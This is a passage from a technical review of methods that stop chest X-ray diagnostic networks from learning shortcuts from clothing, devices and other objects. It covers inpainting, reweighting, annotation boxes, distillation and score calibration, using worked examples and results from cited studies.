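Filtering inside the classifier carries a similar risk. *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) describes a network that smooths out small patches that differ from their surroundings. On everyday photographs with four artificial patches, the network was right 46.3% of the time, compared with 79.8% without patches. Its filter works on squares three, five and seven pixels wide. A button is about that size on the shrunken X-rays that diagnostic models use, but so is a small nodule.

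It is safer to keep the original image and run the diagnostic model on both the original and the edited version. If a finding disappears when the software removes an object, a radiologist should look at the original. Developers could also use a diffusion model to fill the same gap several times. If the diagnosis changes between versions, it depends on the invented tissue.

### When the patch becomes the shortcut

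Inpainting can also replace one shortcut with another. Suppose buttons are more common on healthy people, and a program fills each one with smooth grey. A network trained on the edited images can learn to associate the smooth patches with health.

Patches filled in by averaging pixels are easy to detect because they are smoother than the lung around them. Averaging 25 independent pixels with equal weights reduces their random noise to a fifth. Diffusion models produce more realistic texture, but a network may still detect differences that people cannot see.

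If the program replaces every fastener in the clinic-and-hospital example with a recognisable patch, a model that detects only patches scores 0.638, the same as one that detects only fasteners, so the removal achieves nothing. If the patches are undetectable but the program misses 15% of the fasteners, the score falls to 0.52. In this example, therefore, blending the patches in well matters more than finding every fastener.

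As a control for this problem, researchers can take X-rays without external objects or medical devices, copy onto them the outlines of buttons removed from other patients' images, and fill those areas with the same program. They then compare the diagnostic model's scores before and after. If the filled patches consistently lower the disease score, the model may have learned to associate them with health.

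Filling can also change a score by deleting real detail. Like the test for necklaces, this test therefore needs a second model, trained on images where patches are equally common on sick and healthy people. If only the first model's scores shift, the patch has become a shortcut. If both models' scores shift by the same amount, the lost detail is the more likely cause.

Developers can also check whether the patches are detectable before training a diagnostic model. They can fill random areas in half of a set of object-free X-rays and train a separate network to tell which ones they altered. An AUROC near 0.5 would suggest that the patches are hard to detect. A high value would mean that a diagnostic model could use the patches as a shortcut, although it might not.

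If the patches are detectable, adding decoy patches can break their link to the disease. The developer fills extra areas in images without objects until patches of each size and position are equally common in sick and healthy people at every site. This removes some real lung tissue from the training images, so it makes sense only if the objects themselves would do more harm.

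## What can training do when the objects must stay in the images?

Developers can't remove every object from their training images. Ill patients need their drains and pacemakers, and software that erases buttons misses some and leaves detectable patches in place of others. But they can still choose which images a network learns from, how much each image counts, and whether the network must learn anything besides the diagnosis. The experiments on these choices used medical devices, artificial marks, imaging differences, or patient attributes such as age and sex, but never clothing or jewellery.

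### Clean images or mixed ones?

One policy is to train only on images without objects, so that the network can't learn to associate a zip, for example, with health. But it also can't learn what an X-ray of a healthy person wearing a zip looks like, and its developers won't know how it behaves on clothed patients unless they test it on some.

In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) provide an indirect test. They trained a ResNet-18 to detect pneumothorax on CheXpert images, then added artificial marks to the test images, equally often for sick and healthy people. The AUROC was 0.754 on unmarked images, 0.755 with a small square in a fixed position and 0.752 with a square in varying positions. Faint noise over the whole image lowered it to 0.709.

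A small unfamiliar object therefore doesn't necessarily disturb a network trained without it. But a plastic button might, because it can look like a nodule, whereas a square doesn't look like a collapsed lung.

The alternative is to include objects on purpose, as Schultheiss and colleagues did with the nodule detector that rarely mistook ports for nodules. But the studies of chest drains show that having objects in the data is not enough. Including an object protects against a shortcut only if it is equally common among diseased and healthy patients.

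### Balancing by weight

Developers can create that balance without collecting new images, by making some images count more than others. Each image gets the weight

w = P(object) × P(disease) / P(object, disease)

Here P(object) is the share of images that match this one in whether an object is present, P(disease) is the share that match it in whether disease is present, and P(object, disease) is the share that match it in both. In the invented clinic-and-hospital pool, 32.5% of images show a fastener, 22.5% show disease and 2.5% show both, so an image showing both gets a weight of 0.325 × 0.225 / 0.025 = 2.93.

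| | Images | Weight | Images × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, fastener | 50 | 2.93 | 146 |
| Diseased, no fastener | 400 | 0.76 | 304 |
| Healthy, fastener | 600 | 0.84 | 504 |
| Healthy, no fastener | 950 | 1.10 | 1,046 |

During training, the program multiplies each image's error by its weight, or draws images in proportion to their weights. The weighted disease rate is 22.5% whether or not the image shows a fastener. The AUROC of a model that detects only fasteners falls from 0.638 to 0.50.

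These weights balance the pool as a whole but distort each site. At the clinic, the weighted disease rate becomes 15.5% with a fastener and 3.5% without. At the hospital, it becomes 69.9% with a fastener and 31.5% without. Networks can identify which site an X-ray came from almost perfectly, so a network could learn that a fastener is a sign of disease within each site.

Balancing disease against site works better here. The formula is the same, with "site" in place of "object". Diseased patients then get a weight of 4.5 at the clinic and 0.56 at the hospital, while healthy patients get 0.82 and 1.29. The disease rate becomes 22.5% at both sites, for patients with and without a fastener, and nobody has to label the fasteners. This works because fasteners and disease were independent within each site. If they weren't, the developer would need a weight for every combination of site, object and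 disease.

Weighting makes the clinic's 50 diseased patients count as 225, so a network may memorise them instead of learning what they have in common. The 450 diseased images also carry only about as much information as 178 equally weighted ones, by a standard formula, (Σw)²/Σw².

Reweighting the training images doesn't help if a combination is missing altogether, for instance if nobody with the disease wears a necklace. Developers could generate the missing images instead. Xing and colleagues tried this for a different shortcut, the direction of the beam through the chest. They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs on sets where direction predicted fluid, and added copies of the images with the direction edited. This reduced the networks' reliance on direction without making them worse at detecting fluid. The researchers checked the result with images from a separate editing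 tool, so a network could not do well merely by adapting to artefacts from the first.

### Marking where the disease is

Radiologists can draw a box around each fracture instead of labelling the whole image. If training penalises boxes in the wrong place, responding to a zip doesn't improve the network's score. The radiologists don't have to know about the zip or label it.

*Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) compares a model trained on whole-image labels with one trained on bounding boxes. The two did about equally well on 2,922 images from the same source as the training data, but the model trained on boxes did better on images from other sources. Its AUROC for fracture was 0.67 on 4,376 NIH images, compared with 0.51 for the model trained on whole-image labels, and 0.78 on 24,536 PadChest images, compared with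 0.55.

The model trained on whole-image labels was thus close to guessing about fractures at other hospitals, as one would expect if it had learned something specific to its own. However, the models also differed in design and image resolution. A fracture can be a very thin line, so higher resolution may explain part of the gain. The study didn't measure the effect of any particular object, and some shortcut learning remained, according to the paper.

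Rueckel and colleagues measured the effect of chest tubes on two pneumothorax prototypes. The gap between images with and without a tube shrank from 0.166 for the first prototype to 0.061 for the second. Outlines probably account for much of the improvement, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. The first prototype already had outlines for 47% of its pneumothorax images, and the second also trained on images from other hospitals, including a few from the hospital that supplied the test images.

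The second prototype relied on tubes mostly for pneumothoraces less than 1 cm deep. Rueckel and colleagues suggest that this is because many of these were too small to outline, so few got into the training set. They also suggest that outlines would protect against confounders nobody has thought of. That would be the main reason to use outlines for clothing, but they tested only tubes.

Another way to use location is to make the model examine the lungs in patches. Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020), in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, outlined the lungs, then classified the patches most likely to contain a pneumothorax. They report comparable performance with and without chest tubes, and their system found cases that had been missed. A patch can still contain a tube or a button, so this approach reduces the opportunity for a shortcut but doesn't remove it.

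### Reusing features from another diagnosis

Transfer learning means training a network on one task and reusing what it has learned for another. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) used it to keep a heart-failure model from relying on a shortcut, the patient's age. They studied 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at a Michigan hospital. They made age predict heart failure perfectly in the training data and removed the link in the test data.

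A network trained in the usual way had an AUROC of 0.66. The alternative had three stages:

1. Train a network on two large public collections of chest X-rays.
2. Train it further to detect pneumonia in the Michigan patients, where pneumonia was not tied to age.
3. Freeze everything except the last layer, and train that layer on the skewed heart-failure data.

Training only the last layer after stage 1 raised the AUROC to 0.84, though with only 111 test patients the confidence intervals (0.54 to 0.77 and 0.73 to 0.92) overlap slightly. The last layer has only about a thousand weights and can only combine features that were useful for pneumonia. Some of the gain may come from the extra chest X-rays in stage 1, but a network trained on the same X-rays did worse when all its layers were then allowed to change.

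The only object in the study was the pacemaker, which 9% of the patients had. A network could detect pacemakers with an AUROC of 0.97, yet correlating them with heart failure in the training data caused no measurable drop in performance, though the error bars were wide because there were few cases. The rise from 0.66 to 0.84 is therefore evidence about age and not about objects.

The method also requires a first task free of the shortcut. Jabbour and colleagues blurred images by slightly different amounts and tied the blur to the diagnosis. A weak link between blur and pneumonia did little harm, but when the link was strong and the blur easy to detect, most of the benefit disappeared. Clothing would cause this problem in the clinic-and-hospital pool, where any disease that is more common at the hospital is linked to fasteners in the same way. Pneumonia would therefore be no safer as a first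 task than heart failure.

Using a large medical foundation model doesn't by itself stop a classifier from relying on these objects. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) reports that such models detected pneumothorax well on images with a chest tube and failed on images without one. Their features evidently include information about tubes, which a new last layer can learn to use.

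### Learning from a clean teacher

In distillation, one network (the student) learns partly by imitating another (the teacher). Boland and colleagues trained a teacher on a small set of images without artificial marks, and a student on a larger set where the marks predicted pneumothorax.

They first examined where a shortcut appears inside a network, by attaching a small classifier to each layer and measuring how far its outputs were from 0.5. Networks trained on noisy images became overconfident in the earliest layers. Networks trained on images with squares became overconfident only in later layers, because a shape takes more layers to detect than a simple texture like noise. A button or necklace would presumably also cause overconfidence only in later layers.

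The student therefore had to match the teacher at several depths:

loss = diagnostic error + Σ αᵢ·KL(pᵢ‖qᵢ)

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the student's and teacher's predicted probabilities at layer i, KL measures how much they differ, and αᵢ sets how much each layer counts. Matching only the final output worked much less well. With a fixed square that predicted the diagnosis perfectly in training, the AUROC was 0.640 when the student matched the final output alone and 0.747 when it also matched five inner layers.

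The table compares this with other methods. Each figure is the difference in the share of pneumothoraces detected between images where the square's presence fits the training pattern and images where it doesn't, so 0 is ideal. The percentages show how closely the square followed the diagnosis in training.

| Training method | Fixed square, 95% | Fixed square, 75% | Moving square, 95% | Moving square, 75% |
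|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| GroupDRO | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| CutMix | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Distillation | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

GroupDRO concentrates training on whichever combination of object and disease the network handles worst. Just Train Twice trains a network, gives extra weight to the images the network got wrong and trains again. CutMix pastes patches of one training image into another.

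Distillation was clearly best when the square was a near-perfect clue. At 75%, CutMix did about as well, and it needs no teacher or object labels. Clothing is probably a weaker clue still, so the simpler method may be enough, as long as the pasted patches don't cover the disease. The comparison also favours distillation, because only the student had a teacher trained on unmarked images, and Boland and colleagues didn't tune the other methods for their data.

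The teacher's images have to be quite clean. When moving squares appeared on 15% of the teacher's diseased images and none of its healthy ones, the student was hardly affected. Fixed squares began to reduce performance at 5%, so even a few necklaces could do the same, since they also vary little in position. The teacher's image set can be small and can come from another hospital, although the teacher then needs more images. About 400 from MIMIC-CXR worked less well than about 140 from CheXpert.

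### Does simple balancing do as well?

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs on about 100,000 chest X-rays from CheXpert, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. Their simplest remedy was to repeat images from the rarer combinations of sex and disease. They compared this with methods that change what the network learns. One penalises the network if a second classifier can predict the patient's sex from its internal features. Others divide those features into a set for the disease and a set for sex, and penalise any statistical dependence between the two.

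On the X-rays, adding these methods to balancing gave no improvement over balancing alone. But the combination did best across all three datasets in the study, which also included handwritten digits and retinal scans. Balancing is therefore a sensible first step, and a developer who wants to use a more complicated method should show that it improves on balancing.

A comparison on real chest drains is less favourable to balancing. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, leave the network as it is and correct its scores afterwards. Suppose that in the training data 75% of people with a drain have a pneumothorax, and 25% of those without. A network will tend to build these rates into its scores. To remove them, convert each score to odds, p/(1 − p), and calculate

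new odds = old odds × [π*/(1 − π*)] / [π/(1 − π)]

where π is the disease rate in the patient's group and π* is a common rate for everyone, such as 50%. A score of 0.60 with a drain becomes 0.33, and a score of 0.40 without one becomes 0.67. In practice, Kina and Petersen fitted a separate correction curve to each group.

A DenseNet-121 tested on CheXpert had an AUROC of 0.23, far worse than guessing, at telling pneumothoraces without a drain from healthy lungs with a drain. Correction raised this to 0.73. In the opposite comparison, where only the pneumothoraces had drains, the AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.73. The correction doesn't change the order of patients within the group with drains or the group without, so the network must already have been detecting signs of pneumothorax that the effect of the drain had outweighed.

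Retraining only the last layer on a small balanced set did worse than the correction, scoring 0.56 against 0.73 on the harmonic mean of the two comparisons. The test set had only 100 images, 25 of each kind. That is enough to establish the rise from 0.23, but an AUROC of 0.73 has a margin of error of about ±0.14, so differences of a few hundredths between the better methods mean little.

The correction can also go too far. The researchers applied it to MedImageInsight, a foundation model whose features they left frozen. The AUROC for distinguishing people with a pneumothorax but no drain from people with a drain but no pneumothorax rose from 0.64 to 0.89. For distinguishing people with both from people with neither, it fell from 0.90 to 0.73. The corrected model did better on the first task than the second, which suggests that it had begun to treat drains as evidence against a pneumothorax.

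Gains may also disappear at another hospital. *On Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Fair Chest X-ray Classification under Distribution Shift* describes tests of five methods against shortcuts based on patients' demographics. The methods could close the gaps between groups on the original data, but the improvement often didn't carry over to five outside hospitals. Closing the gaps also sometimes worsened other measures of performance. A developer who balances the training set for necklaces should therefore repeat the necklace test at each new site.

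### What developers would have to label

Most of these methods require labels for which images show the object, but datasets rarely include them for clothing. Weighting by object, GroupDRO and the methods that separate features need these labels for the training images. Kina and Petersen's correction also needs one for every new patient, and a wrong label in the example above would make the odds nine times too high or too low.

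A detector could supply the labels, but its errors would weaken the correction. Suppose it finds 76% of the fasteners in the clinic-and-hospital pool and wrongly flags 10% of the other images, about what the object-CXR baseline could manage. If the images were weighted by these labels, a model that detects only real fasteners would still score 0.59, compared with 0.64 without weighting and 0.50 with perfect labels, so about two thirds of the shortcut would remain.

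For clothing, the more practical options are those that don't need object labels. Developers usually know which site an image came from, so they can balance disease rates across sites. Boxes and outlines around the disease take radiologists time to draw, but they don't require a list of suspected shortcuts. To train a teacher model on clean images, someone has to look through a few hundred images and leave out those with visible objects.

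Training cannot restore anatomy that an object has hidden, and training on such images could do harm. If a steel clip covers a nodule and the label comes from a CT scan, the X-ray is labelled "nodule" even though only the clip is visible. This pushes the network towards treating clips as a sign of nodules. Developers can leave those images out of the training set.
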